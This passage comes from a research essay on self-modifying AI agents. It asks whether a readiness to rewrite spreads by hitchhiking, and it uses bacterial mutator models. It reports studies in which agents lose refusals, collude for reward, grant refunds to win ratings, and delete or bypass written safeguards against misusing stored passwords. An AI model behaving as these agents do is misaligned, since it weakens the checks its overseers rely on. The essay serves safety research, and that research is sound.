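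*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that explores on its own and builds up a library of skills, but by default a timer starts the exploration every six minutes, a rate the designer chose. In the system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the agent records lessons after each attempt at a task and decides how many new skills to write, including none. Live-SWE-agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the first software agent to evolve continuously while it runs, changes its own tools as it works. Agents like the last two could differ in how often they change themselves. To show that offspring inherit these differences, researchers would have to copy the agents over several generations and compare parents with offspring.

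### Inherited skill at rewriting

The best evidence for inheritance comes from agents that can edit their own improvement procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends DGM by combining two agents in one editable program. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* edits both the task agent and itself, including its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The language model, the benchmark, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stay fixed.

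They let these hyperagents evolve on two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Then they moved the task agent, the meta agent or both to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent had 50 iterations to improve the task agent and could not change itself during that time.

| What they transferred | Median gain in test score | 95% confidence interval |
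|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. It had started, for example, to track scores across generations and keep notes on which changes had failed. Skill at rewriting can therefore pass to a copy separately from skill at the task. The same team repeated the transfer with agents from a version of DGM with a fixed improvement procedure and found no gain.

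The size of the effect is less certain. Each condition had only five runs, and the interval for the task agent alone is very wide. The untrained agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of any gain comes from fixing the format. In a longer test, hyperagents could keep editing everything for 200 iterations. Transferred components gave some of them a head start, but those without had almost caught up by the end, scoring 0.610 against 0.640. That difference is not statistically significant.

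This is inherited evolvability, and it may have little to do with how often an agent edits itself. Hyperagents do, however, control how much they change in each iteration. They can call the language model as often as they like within a time limit, and could in principle run an evolutionary search inside a single iteration. They also know how many iterations remain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues observed ambitious changes in early generations and small refinements in later ones. That pattern looks like a response to how many iterations remain, and a parent and its child would share that response even if the child had inherited nothing from the parent.

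In a side experiment, hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice and, in every run, soon replaced it with rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing less-explored ones. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the designers' rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. Agents that can edit this rule influence which agents get copied, which no mutator can do, but they can't change the number of iterations.

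### How faithful does inheritance have to be?

If agents pass on a readiness to rewrite, they may not do so reliably. *Phenotype switching of the mutation rate facilitates adaptive evolution* (Lobinska, Pilpel and Ram, 2023) models a similar problem in microbes. A cell can have a high mutation rate without having a mutator gene, for example because it happened to receive a faulty repair protein, and its descendants may lose this state after a few generations. In the model, each offspring of a normal cell becomes a mutator with probability γ₁, and each offspring of a mutator becomes normal with probability γ₂. The population is asexual, and being a mutator has no direct effect on fitness.

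In simulations where mutators mutated 100 times as fast as normal cells, beneficial mutations spread with hardly any change in the share of mutators when either of these switching rates exceeded about 1 in 1,000 per generation. When both rates were 1 in 10,000, each beneficial mutation raised the mutators' share, which was still high when the next beneficial mutation appeared. When mutators reverted only once in a million generations, their share took more than 6,000 generations to return to normal.

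This is because the state has to last as long as the sweep. The chance that a lineage keeps it for t generations is (1 − γ₂)^t. For a sweep of 1,000 generations, this is 90% if γ₂ is 1 in 10,000, 37% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.004% if it is 1 in 100. Much less faithful inheritance could be enough for AI agents if improvements spread among them in a few rounds of copying. A lineage with a 1% chance of losing its readiness in each round still has a 90% chance of keeping it over ten rounds.

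The earlier invented example, in which rewriters leave 1.2 copies for every one that a guard leaves, gives a rough limit. Suppose that a fraction γ of the rewriters' copies come out as guards, and that guards never become rewriters. If a is the rewriters' advantage, here 1.2, their share of the population settles at

1 − aγ / (a − 1)

or 1 − 6γ. With a loss of 1% per round, rewriters end up as 94% of the population. With 5% they reach 70%, and with 10% they fall from their initial 50% to 40%. Above about 17% they disappear.

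Frequent rewriting could push the loss over that limit, because an agent that can edit its instructions can also remove the one that tells it to keep rewriting. If a rewriter makes 20 edits per round and each has a 1% chance of removing that instruction, 18% of its copies will lack it. A mutator gene can also be lost through the mutations it causes, but only a few of the possible mutations would repair the gene.

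When switching is very frequent, selection hardly affects how common mutators are. *E. coli* cells have on average only about one molecule of the repair protein Ada, and cells with none are temporary mutators. Lobinska and colleagues estimate γ₁ at 0.21 and γ₂ at 0.63, so about a quarter of cells are mutators at any time (0.21 / (0.21 + 0.63) = 0.25). Similarly, if agents rewrite themselves when a timer goes off or a task fails, many could be rewriting at any moment without a heritable habit having spread. The population would still benefit. In the model, populations often adapted faster with such unreliable inheritance than with mutator genes.

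Hitchhiking also mattered only when beneficial mutations could build on one another steadily. Removing it from the simulations made no difference on rugged landscapes, where a lineage often has to get worse before it gets better. Improvements to coding agents may not always be steady either, since two agents in the lineage of DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

### When gains leave the lineage that found them

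Lobinska and colleagues also tested what happens when mutations are no longer associated with the mutators that produced them. In every generation, they redistributed the mutations between mutators and normal cells while keeping the total numbers of both the same, and hitchhiking stopped. AI agents that share their improvements do something similar, and recent work suggests that developers have good reason to allow this sharing.

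The Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) system shares information between agents, whereas DGM keeps its branches separate. In each iteration, two parents pool their past code changes, their logs from a failed task and the results, and each then edits itself using the whole pool. Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a DGM-style system that produced the same number of agents with the same models. The best GEA agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks, against 56.7% for the best DGM agent. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

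The difference resembles the effect of recombination on clonal interference. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that agents invented during the SWE-bench runs. The best GEA agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best DGM agent had five, and the other four stayed in the separate branches where other DGM agents had invented them. GEA's best agent drew on 17 ancestors and DGM's on 9.

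Sharing also made repairs faster. When Weng and colleagues deliberately broke an agent's code, the agent recovered in 1.4 iterations on average if it could learn from a healthy partner and 5 if it could not.

GEA shows that improvements can move between lineages and that systems which allow this can perform better. If developers build such systems for that reason, linkage in AI agents will be weaker than in the asexual populations where mutators do best. GEA doesn't show that sharing stops a readiness to rewrite from spreading, because every agent in it rewrites itself on the same schedule.

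A value-guarding agent can go further and take only the finished code. DGM's best agent is a folder of code that works without the search program, so a developer can install it and never let it edit itself again. The tests with other language models suggest that such code often works across models. The value-guarding agent still has to change once for each improvement, and the new code may affect its behaviour in ways that capability tests miss. But it avoids the many failed attempts it took to find the improvement.

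Other kinds of sharing separate gains from habits less cleanly:

- A shared skill library gives every agent the skills, whoever wrote them. If it also contains advice on when to write new skills, it spreads the habit too.
- *Distillation* trains one model on another's output. Training on finished solutions would mainly teach the solutions, while training on full records of an agent revising itself could teach the revising.
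- Merging two models by averaging their weights mixes everything in them, and nobody can easily choose which traits come through.

Hyperagents are an important exception because the most valuable thing to copy from them was the meta agent. Developers who want agents that improve quickly might install a good meta agent in all of them. Readiness to rewrite would then spread through deliberate copying, and weak linkage would not slow it.

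When guards copy only finished improvements, the outcome depends on how long they take. Suppose that rewriters find k improvements per round, that each raises copying success by s, and that guards acquire each one d rounds later. Rewriters are then always about k × d improvements ahead. If L is the rewriters' load, they gain on the guards only when

s × k × d > L

If one improvement arrives every two rounds, each gives a 4% benefit, and the load is 10% (all invented figures), rewriters spread only if guards take more than five rounds to catch up. Open-source code and fast imitation would shorten the delay, while trade secrets and slow safety reviews would lengthen it.

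### The missing test

A direct test would be to record how much each agent in an archive edits itself, then compare the ancestors of the most successful agents with the other agents. The main experiments on DGM, HGM, hyperagents and GEA don't include this comparison. Some of the data may already exist, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues promised to release DGM's full record of code changes, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have released their logs.

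Researchers could first measure inheritance by giving agents from the archive the same task, history and remaining budget, and letting each make any number of edits, including none. If children resemble their parents in how much they edit more than they resemble unrelated agents on the same model, the agents inherit some of their readiness to rewrite. Keeping the conditions the same for all agents would prevent similarities caused by a shared task or budget from being mistaken for inheritance.

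The next step would be to compare the winners' ancestors with other agents that had similar scores at the same point in the run. Without this matching, the ancestors might appear to have edited more only because the search program gives high scorers more turns. Runs that pick parents at random, like those in the hyperagents side experiment, would be a useful control. If edit rates rise just as much in those runs, the cause is a bias in how agents edit themselves, not selection for performance.

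Even a clear difference might reflect a direct advantage of the editing habit, which could help agents on the benchmark before they find any lasting improvement. Chao and Cox dealt with this problem in bacteria by showing that mutators gained nothing for about 60 generations. For agents, researchers could swap components as in the hyperagents transfer, giving some agents only the habit and others only the improvements. If the habit spreads by hitchhiking, the improvements should account for all of the immediate benefit.

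The existing logs can support only part of this test. They show how much agents changed when the program gave them a turn, but not how often they would have chosen to take one. There are also only five independent runs. By chance alone, the winners' ancestors would edit more than their matched rivals in all five about 3% of the time, so a result of four out of five or fewer would be inconclusive. Weng and colleagues put the cost of one run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, so 20 Polyglot runs would cost about $30,000.

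Better reporting would help as well. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of agents for financial markets, recommends that papers on self-evolving agents state what can change, what triggers an update and how much past data the agent uses. Rana and Singh want developers to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing risk management. That assessment could naturally include how closely children's rewrite rates resemble their parents'. If the resemblance were close to zero, selection could make the agents more capable without making them readier to rewrite themselves.

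## Do rewrites made for capability also change an agent's values?

In most published experiments, agents that modify themselves to do better at ordinary tasks score worse on safety tests afterwards. This supports the third link in the hitchhiking argument, that rewriting for capability also changes values, but safety scores are only indirect evidence about values. The argument also requires that values change more in agents that rewrite themselves more, which is harder to show.

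### What the tests measure

Researchers usually record how often an agent refuses harmful requests, how often it carries them out (the *attack success rate*), or what it chooses in an invented situation, such as a customer demanding a refund. Another language model often judges the answers.

These scores can get worse even if the agent's aims stay the same. An agent may become able to finish a harmful task that it was already willing to try. It may also break an instruction that conflicts with one of its values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. None of these agents rewrote themselves. A test that counted only broken instructions would record this behavior as drift. Violations also tended to increase as the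 agents' context grew, so experiments on self-rewriting need a comparison agent that does the same tasks without rewriting itself.

Scores can also stay the same while an agent loses a safeguard, if no test happens to depend on it.

### Four routes to lower safety scores

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four things an agent can change about itself: its model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The table gives one before-and-after result for each kind of change that has one. The figures for weights are from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which reports the 2025 paper's result.

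| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Completes unsafe computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. It then received 160 requests for malicious code, with those strategies in its prompt. Refusals fell from 159 to 87, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases, the agent neither refused nor produced working malicious code. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the increase in harm, but it may better measure the agent's willingness to write malicious code.

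The workflow result may reflect very little change in values. AFlow searched for a workflow that solved more programming exercises, and found one that generates three answers and combines them. The combining step sometimes selected a more detailed and more harmful answer. If each answer had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% observed. This is only a rough comparison, because three answers from the same model to the same request are unlikely to be independent, but it shows how a refusal rate can fall sharply while the model's own tendency to refuse stays the same.

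Shao and colleagues had eight models write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. The researchers did not test the agents before they began making tools, so this result can't show a change. The insecure code may also come from the agents' lack of skill rather than their values.

The results on weights matter most for hitchhiking, because Shao and colleagues tracked the decline in safety over time. They used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. All the Absolute-Zero models they tested, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, became less safe, and so did a 70-billion-parameter model trained by a different method. This happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps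 and tested them every ten. Safety scores fell gradually with more self-training, as hitchhiking requires. The experiment did not include the same models trained for as many steps on data from another source, so further training of any kind could have caused the decline.

### Harmless experience with unchanged weights

An agent can also become less safe without any training. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless web and household tasks, let them store what they learned, and then tested them on harmful requests. They did this with seven models without changing the weights, and the attack success rate rose for every model on all three safety tests.

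Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the stored experience and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount. The table shows the attack success rate on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks.

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
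| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out prompt length as the main cause. Every row shows an increase, though for Claude it is only five tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved experience describing how to carry out a task, such as finding an object and then picking it up. The memory contained many examples of acting and none of declining to act. In other cases, the experience mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. Such cases made up 0–17% of the total on BrowserART and 18–39% on a household-task test, depending on the model. They are better evidence of improved competence than of changed values.

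Nothing in this experiment rewarded unsafe behaviour, so the decline was a by-product of learning to do harmless tasks. Copies of the agent that include its memory would inherit the decline.

### Comparing agents with and without self-modification

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to show that self-modification causes particular failures. Their benchmark puts a personal assistant in a simulated workspace of emails, calendars, contacts and financial records. Each of its 48 task sequences has five tasks during which the assistant can modify its instructions, memory procedures or tools, followed by five safety tests with self-modification switched off. A paired assistant that never modified itself takes the same tests. Every test has a safe solution, so no assistant has to cause harm to complete it.

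Across three models, the self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), while their unmodified partners failed none. The self-modifying assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%. But the safety gap is partly a result of the method, because a search program rewrote the tasks to look for tests that the self-modifying assistant failed and its partner passed. The partners' lack of failures is therefore weak evidence of how safe they were in general.

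Including every test tried in the search gives a fairer comparison. On these tests, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and their partners failed 833 (24.3%). Both failed in 591 cases, more than half of the self-modifying assistants' failures. Only the self-modifying assistant failed in 514 cases, and only its partner failed in 242. The remaining gap of 8 percentage points probably still overstates the average effect of self-modification, because the search was for tests that would produce such a gap.

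Researchers can trace some of the failures to a saved change. One assistant wrote a tool that left private details in its output unless the caller asked to remove them. Others saved a rule that suited one task as a rule for every task. Changes to tools led to failure in 56% of tests, changes to instructions in 39%, and changes to memory in 37%.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the failures in their comparison only to self-modification as a whole. They would need to compare two assistants that differ in a single change to attribute failures to that change.

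### When reward causes the drift

Values can also change because the new behaviour is rewarded. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose prompts included a record of their past actions and rewards. In one experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. An agent that refused kept what it had, so colluding had a higher expected return than refusing if it was more likely than not to succeed.

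Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents against collusion. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, this training reduced the initial collusion rate from 77% to 57% or 36%, depending on the method. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to collude over three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero. The agents and the learning process were the same in both cases, so reward is the likely cause of the difference. Learning from experience can therefore also strengthen the intended behaviour when violations fail.

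In their other main experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems directly, which deducted 0.2 from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. To make up for the larger deduction, the tool had to raise the chance of success by 42 percentage points on easy problems but only 10 points on hard ones. After practice on easy problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used the tool on 25% of hard problems, down from 45%. In a version trained to use the tool, the rate fell from 57% to 17% and accuracy from 59% to 45%. Reward explains why the agents stopped using the tool on easy problems. Carrying the habit over to hard ones was a side effect that lowered their reward.

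Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect in a customer service agent. Its safety stayed stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. The timing is approximate because each measurement used only ten test questions, but the one rewarded refund seems to have mattered more than the number of updates.

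Reward-driven change is predictable in a simple case. Suppose that a model writes six answers to each question, a judge picks the best two, and the model trains on those. If each answer gets a score for some value, such as willingness to take risks, then selection shifts the average score by roughly

shift ≈ spread × correlation

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the answers' scores, and the correlation is between those scores and the judge's preferences. Their product is the covariance term of the Price equation applied to answers. A spread of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 give a shift of 0.15 per round. Even a judge that rewards only correct answers makes the model more willing to take risks if those answers happen to be the riskier ones.

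A 2026 experiment tested this on two small models that had been given a preference for risky gambles or insecure code. The spread, the correlation and the mix of answers in the first round predicted where the value would end up with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. In one run where the value had climbed near the top of the scale, switching to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the trend. The forecasts were less reliable when the correlation itself changed during training. Such changes sometimes sent runs that differed only in their random seed in opposite directions.

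Unsafe behaviour that earns reward needs a different remedy from unsafe behaviour that arises as a by-product of rewrites made for capability. If the behaviour earns reward, selection favours it directly, and even a lineage that rarely rewrites itself will tend to acquire it eventually, so developers have to change the reward. If it is a by-product, it depends on what else each rewrite changes, and separating values from the parts under revision could prevent it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to evidence that safety training reduces reasoning performance. If so, selection for performance would favour rewrites that undo the effects of that training.

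### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured both kinds of loss in the same systems. They studied agents that revise the written instructions around a fixed model and keep a revision only if it passes an *acceptance gate*, usually a comparison of scores on a batch of tasks. In one environment, the agent's notes contained another user's password, and four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using it. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the safeguards were each enough to prevent misuse, so deleting one while the other remained caused almost no visible harm.

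To see which deletions a gate would let through, So and colleagues proposed removing one safeguard at a time over eight rounds. Whether a deletion passes depends mainly on

z = g√n / σ

where g is the average gain in task success from the deletion, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the old and new versions on a task. The following figures use their normal approximation and ignore ties.

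| z | Passes if the score is higher | Passes if the gain is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics, citing Kimura and Tomoko Ohta. A safeguard is lost through *drift* when its z is near 0 and chance decides whether its deletion passes, and through *selection* when its z is large because the agent really does better without it. A significance test prevents most losses through drift but few through selection.

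The experiments mostly agreed. When the safeguards barely reduced performance, gates that accepted any higher score let through 48% of the safeguard deletions, and five of six runs ended without adequate protection. Gates that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%, and all six runs kept adequate protection. In a second environment, where agents had only three steps to clean up files, using all four safeguards together reduced DeepSeek's success rate from 100% to 30%. There, seven of 12 runs ended without adequate protection even with the significance test.

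Larger batches made this worse, because they let the gate detect smaller gains. When one safeguard reduced success by 15 percentage points, all six runs with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it. Better measurement of capability can therefore speed up the loss of safeguards that the measurement doesn't cover.

The lost safeguards mattered when So and colleagues switched the finished agents to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. Among agents that were still safe with DeepSeek, those selected by gates without a significance test misused passwords in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those selected by gates with one. With two stronger models, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. An agent's safety score therefore depends on both its scaffold and its model, and a scaffold can lose safeguards for many generations before a change of model reveals the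 loss.

These deletions resemble the nearly neutral mutations that accumulate in bacterial mutators, but most of the experiments don't test hitchhiking, because each proposed change was a single deletion that could not ride along with an unrelated improvement. In another experiment, So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, which could change several things at once. All three of its final agents kept the password rules word for word. Two also gained a line telling the agent to log in with the stored passwords, and with Qwen3-30B these two misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs. This is closer to hitchhiking, except that GEPA's gains in task performance disappeared on new tasks.

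### Agents that edit their own value statements

Safety tests infer values from behaviour, but an agent's instructions can also state them. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements based on a psychological theory of human values. One statement favoured openness to change, including bold changes over safe ones, and another favoured conservation. Each agent improved a program over 15 sessions, with ten runs per statement on each of six tasks.

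With the statements fixed, an agent with the openness statement outscored one with the conservation statement in about 79% of pairings across the six tasks, and in every pairing on a programming-contest problem. Developers who kept the best programs would therefore also select the openness statement. This would select directly for a readiness to make large changes, without hitchhiking. The openness statement gave no advantage on one of the six tasks, a number game, or on the contest problem when Liang and colleagues used Claude Haiku, a much weaker model.

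On the contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite their statements in every session. Most statements became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. The spread in performance between agents that started with different statements shrank by about two thirds. Agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better.

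This is the most direct evidence that agents working to improve performance will also rewrite their stated values if they can. But the values concern how to write code, and the result provides little evidence about honesty or harm. It also suggests that selection between agents weakens as they revise their values and start to perform similarly.

### Cases without decline, and repairs

Some agents did not drift. Han and colleagues set up a bargaining game in which eight agents had to push a shared number up or down, depending on their assigned role. Over six rounds, a model trained to keep to its role rarely departed from it, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often. In several other test environments, So and colleagues found that strong models avoided harm without any written safeguards, so losing the safeguards may make no difference in such cases.

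In Shao and colleagues' experiments, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered just over a quarter of the earlier drop. Additional safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to only 62.75%.

It worked better to check each change before the agent kept it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that two updates can earn the same task score but differ in safety. In one of its simple grid worlds, an agent can reach its destination in the same number of moves with or without knocking sushi off a conveyor belt. For each proposed update, DoppelVet looks for an alternative with the same task score but visibly different behaviour. It then runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model which is less safe.

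With DoppelVet, safety got worse at some point in 0.43% of grid-world runs over ten generations of updates, down from 30.39%, and no run ended less safe than it began. DoppelVet leaves the agent unchanged if it finds no suitable alternative, so part of the improvement may come from accepting fewer updates. It was less accurate at spotting harmful updates in customer service conversations than in the grid worlds.

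Protecting the safety instructions from editing also worked. In four of So and colleagues' runs, a model could rewrite everything else. All four final agents kept their safeguards and solved more ordinary tasks than agents from any other runs with free rewriting. Where safeguards got in the way of tasks, protecting the most important one kept all six runs safe and reduced task success by 5 percentage points, compared with 35 points for a stricter gate that kept three safeguards.

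Zhao and colleagues tried another repair, adding examples of refusing harmful tasks to an agent's memory. Attacks then succeeded less often, but the agent also refused more harmless requests. The performance lost by keeping values stable thus ranges from none to a large amount, depending on the task and the method.

All these repairs rely on people to choose what to protect or how to check it. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, it is still an open question whether an agent can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input.

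### Does more rewriting mean more drift?

None of these studies compares agents that differ only in how often they rewrite themselves. Shao and colleagues' 200-step curves show the same models at different steps. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe when they retrieved more stored experiences for each task, but an agent could retrieve many experiences from a memory that it seldom updates.

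The comparison of gates in *Masked Erosion* comes closest to testing this. The gates received the same kind of proposals but accepted different numbers of them, and the agents that accepted more changes lost more protection. But this result was almost guaranteed because every proposal deleted a safeguard. It doesn't show how often an ordinary improvement weakens one.

The effect of selection also depends on whether drift levels off. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate rose quickly at first and then mostly levelled off. In their longest run, it went from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps, a difference of some 20 tests out of 657. Suppose drift stops after 50 rewrites. An agent that rewrites itself ten times per round reaches that point in five rounds, and one that rewrites itself once per round reaches it in 50. After that, their values are equally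 degraded, so selection between them would no longer change the population's average values. If drift keeps accumulating, as in the self-training curves, the gap between them keeps growing.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign copies of one agent to make different numbers of updates, for example 5, 20 or 80, while working on the same tasks with the same computing time. They would then compare the copies' safety on new tests, including tests with a different model in the same scaffold.

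Researchers could also install the finished improvements in a copy of the agent that had never rewritten itself. If the copy became as unsafe as the agent that made the improvements, the improvements themselves would be causing the drift, and value-guarding agents that adopted them would drift too. If the copy stayed safe, the drift would have come from other changes made along the way, and value-guarding agents could adopt the improvements without it.

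## What happens when value-guarding and self-rewriting agents compete?

Self-rewriting agents tend to win while there are still improvements to find. Once those run out, agents that have stopped changing can win, but by then most of them may be descended from self-rewriting agents and keep whatever values their ancestors had drifted to. These conclusions come from models of this competition, since nobody has tested them with real agents.

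The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 for value-guarding: an agent should protect its goal when it modifies itself, because it is more likely to reach the goal if its later versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that keeps an edit only because a test score rose does neither, so its values can drift even if it never chooses new ones.

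### A model of guards and rewriters

No published model has guards and rewriters competing on exactly these terms. The model below is derived from standard results in population genetics, and its figures for AI agents are only examples.

Suppose a population has 1,000 agents and developers copy agents whole. Each guard makes one rewrite per round, and each rewriter makes r. One rewrite in 100,000 is an improvement that takes over the population, and takeovers are quick. One rewrite in 50 changes the agent's values without affecting how often developers copy it. The model leaves out load, which would hold the rewriters back.

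In a population of guards, an improvement takes over every 100 rounds on average, because 1,000 agents make 1,000 rewrites per round. They also make 20 value changes per round. Only one of today's agents will be the ancestor of the whole future population, and a neutral value change doesn't affect which one. Each change therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading to every agent, so an average of 0.02 changes per round do.

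The population size cancels out. If each of N agents produces neutral changes at rate u, and each change has a 1/N chance of spreading to everyone, changes accumulate at the rate

K = N × u × 1/N = u

Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015) trace this result to Kimura in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*. It also holds when sweeps occur, because although a sweep spreads the winning lineage's value changes through the whole population at once, that lineage accumulated them at rate u like any other.

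The *drift per unit of capability* is the number of value changes that spread for each improvement that spreads. Among guards, 0.02 value changes spread per round and an improvement spreads every 100 rounds, which gives 0.02 × 100 = 2. Among rewriters with r = 10, 0.2 value changes spread per round and an improvement spreads every ten rounds, which also gives 2. These rewriters therefore reach any given capability with the same value drift as guards, but in a tenth of the time.

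The figure is higher while rewriters are still taking over. A single rewriter among 999 guards hardly speeds up the search, so the next improvement still takes about 100 rounds. The rewriter's lineage has roughly a 1% chance of producing it. If it does, it will have made about 20 value changes by then, ten times the usual number, and all of them spread at once.

### More rewriting or more agents

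Value drift per unit of capability stays constant only if improvements arrive one at a time. When several improved lineages compete at once, which is called clonal interference, many of the extra improvements that self-rewriting agents find lose out to one another. Their extra value changes still accumulate in whichever lineage wins, so values drift more for each unit of capability gained.

In a common approximation, the speed of improvement under clonal interference is proportional to

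log(N × s) / [log(s/Ub)]²

where s is the benefit of a typical improvement and Ub is the rate at which each agent finds them. In Ferrare and Good's simulated population of 100 million, N × s is 1 million and s/Ub is 1,000. Rewriting ten times as often cuts s/Ub to 100, which reduces its logarithm by a third and makes improvement (3/2)², or 2.25, times as fast. Value drift becomes ten times as fast, so drift per unit of capability rises 4.4-fold.

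The table compares this with running ten times as many agents, each at the original rewrite rate. The total number of rewrites is the same in both rows, and the figures are multiples of the original values.

| Change | Value drift | Improvement, one at a time | Drift per unit of capability | Improvement, clonal interference | Drift per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many rewrites per agent | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.4 |
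| Ten times as many agents | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.86 |

Spreading the rewrites over more agents leads to less value drift for the same capability in both cases. When improvements arrive one at a time, it doesn't slow improvement either. Under clonal interference, extra agents barely speed up improvement, so developers in a hurry would still prefer more rewriting to more agents.

The *E. coli* figures imply a larger effect than the example. A hundredfold rise in the mutation rate sped up adaptation in the LTEE less than twofold, so neutral changes per unit of adaptation rose more than 50-fold. If the same held for AI agents, rewriters would go through over 50 times as many value changes as guards to reach the same capability. If each change goes in a random direction, many cancel out and the typical distance grows with the square root of their number, so 50 times as many changes would move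 values only about seven times as far.

Extra agents reduce drift per unit of capability only if their descendants have a chance of taking over. Allen and colleagues show that K = u can fail when some positions in a population matter more than others. In their most extreme example, copies spread outward from one hub and never back into it, so the whole population ends up with every neutral change that arises in the hub and no change that arises elsewhere. Neutral changes then accumulate at a rate of N × h × u, where h is the hub's share of all replacements. With 1,000 agents and a hub that accounts for 1% of replacements, that is ten times the rate in an evenly mixed population.

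A company that regularly replaces all its deployed agents with copies of one main version has this structure. Value changes and improvements in the replaced agents don't carry over to future agents unless developers copy those agents' discoveries into the main version.

### What bacteria lose when selection isn't looking

The LTEE also shows what neutral mutations, the bacterial counterpart of value drift, can damage. Its bacteria live on glucose, so their ability to grow on most other nutrients has little effect on their success. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) measured how fast strains frozen at two points in the experiment grew on a range of nutrients. The table counts combinations of strain and nutrient. The 50,000-generation mutator figures and the 20,000-generation non-mutator figures were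 calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| Strains | Faster than the ancestor, 20,000 generations | Slower, 20,000 generations | Faster, 50,000 generations | Slower, 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| Non-mutators | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |

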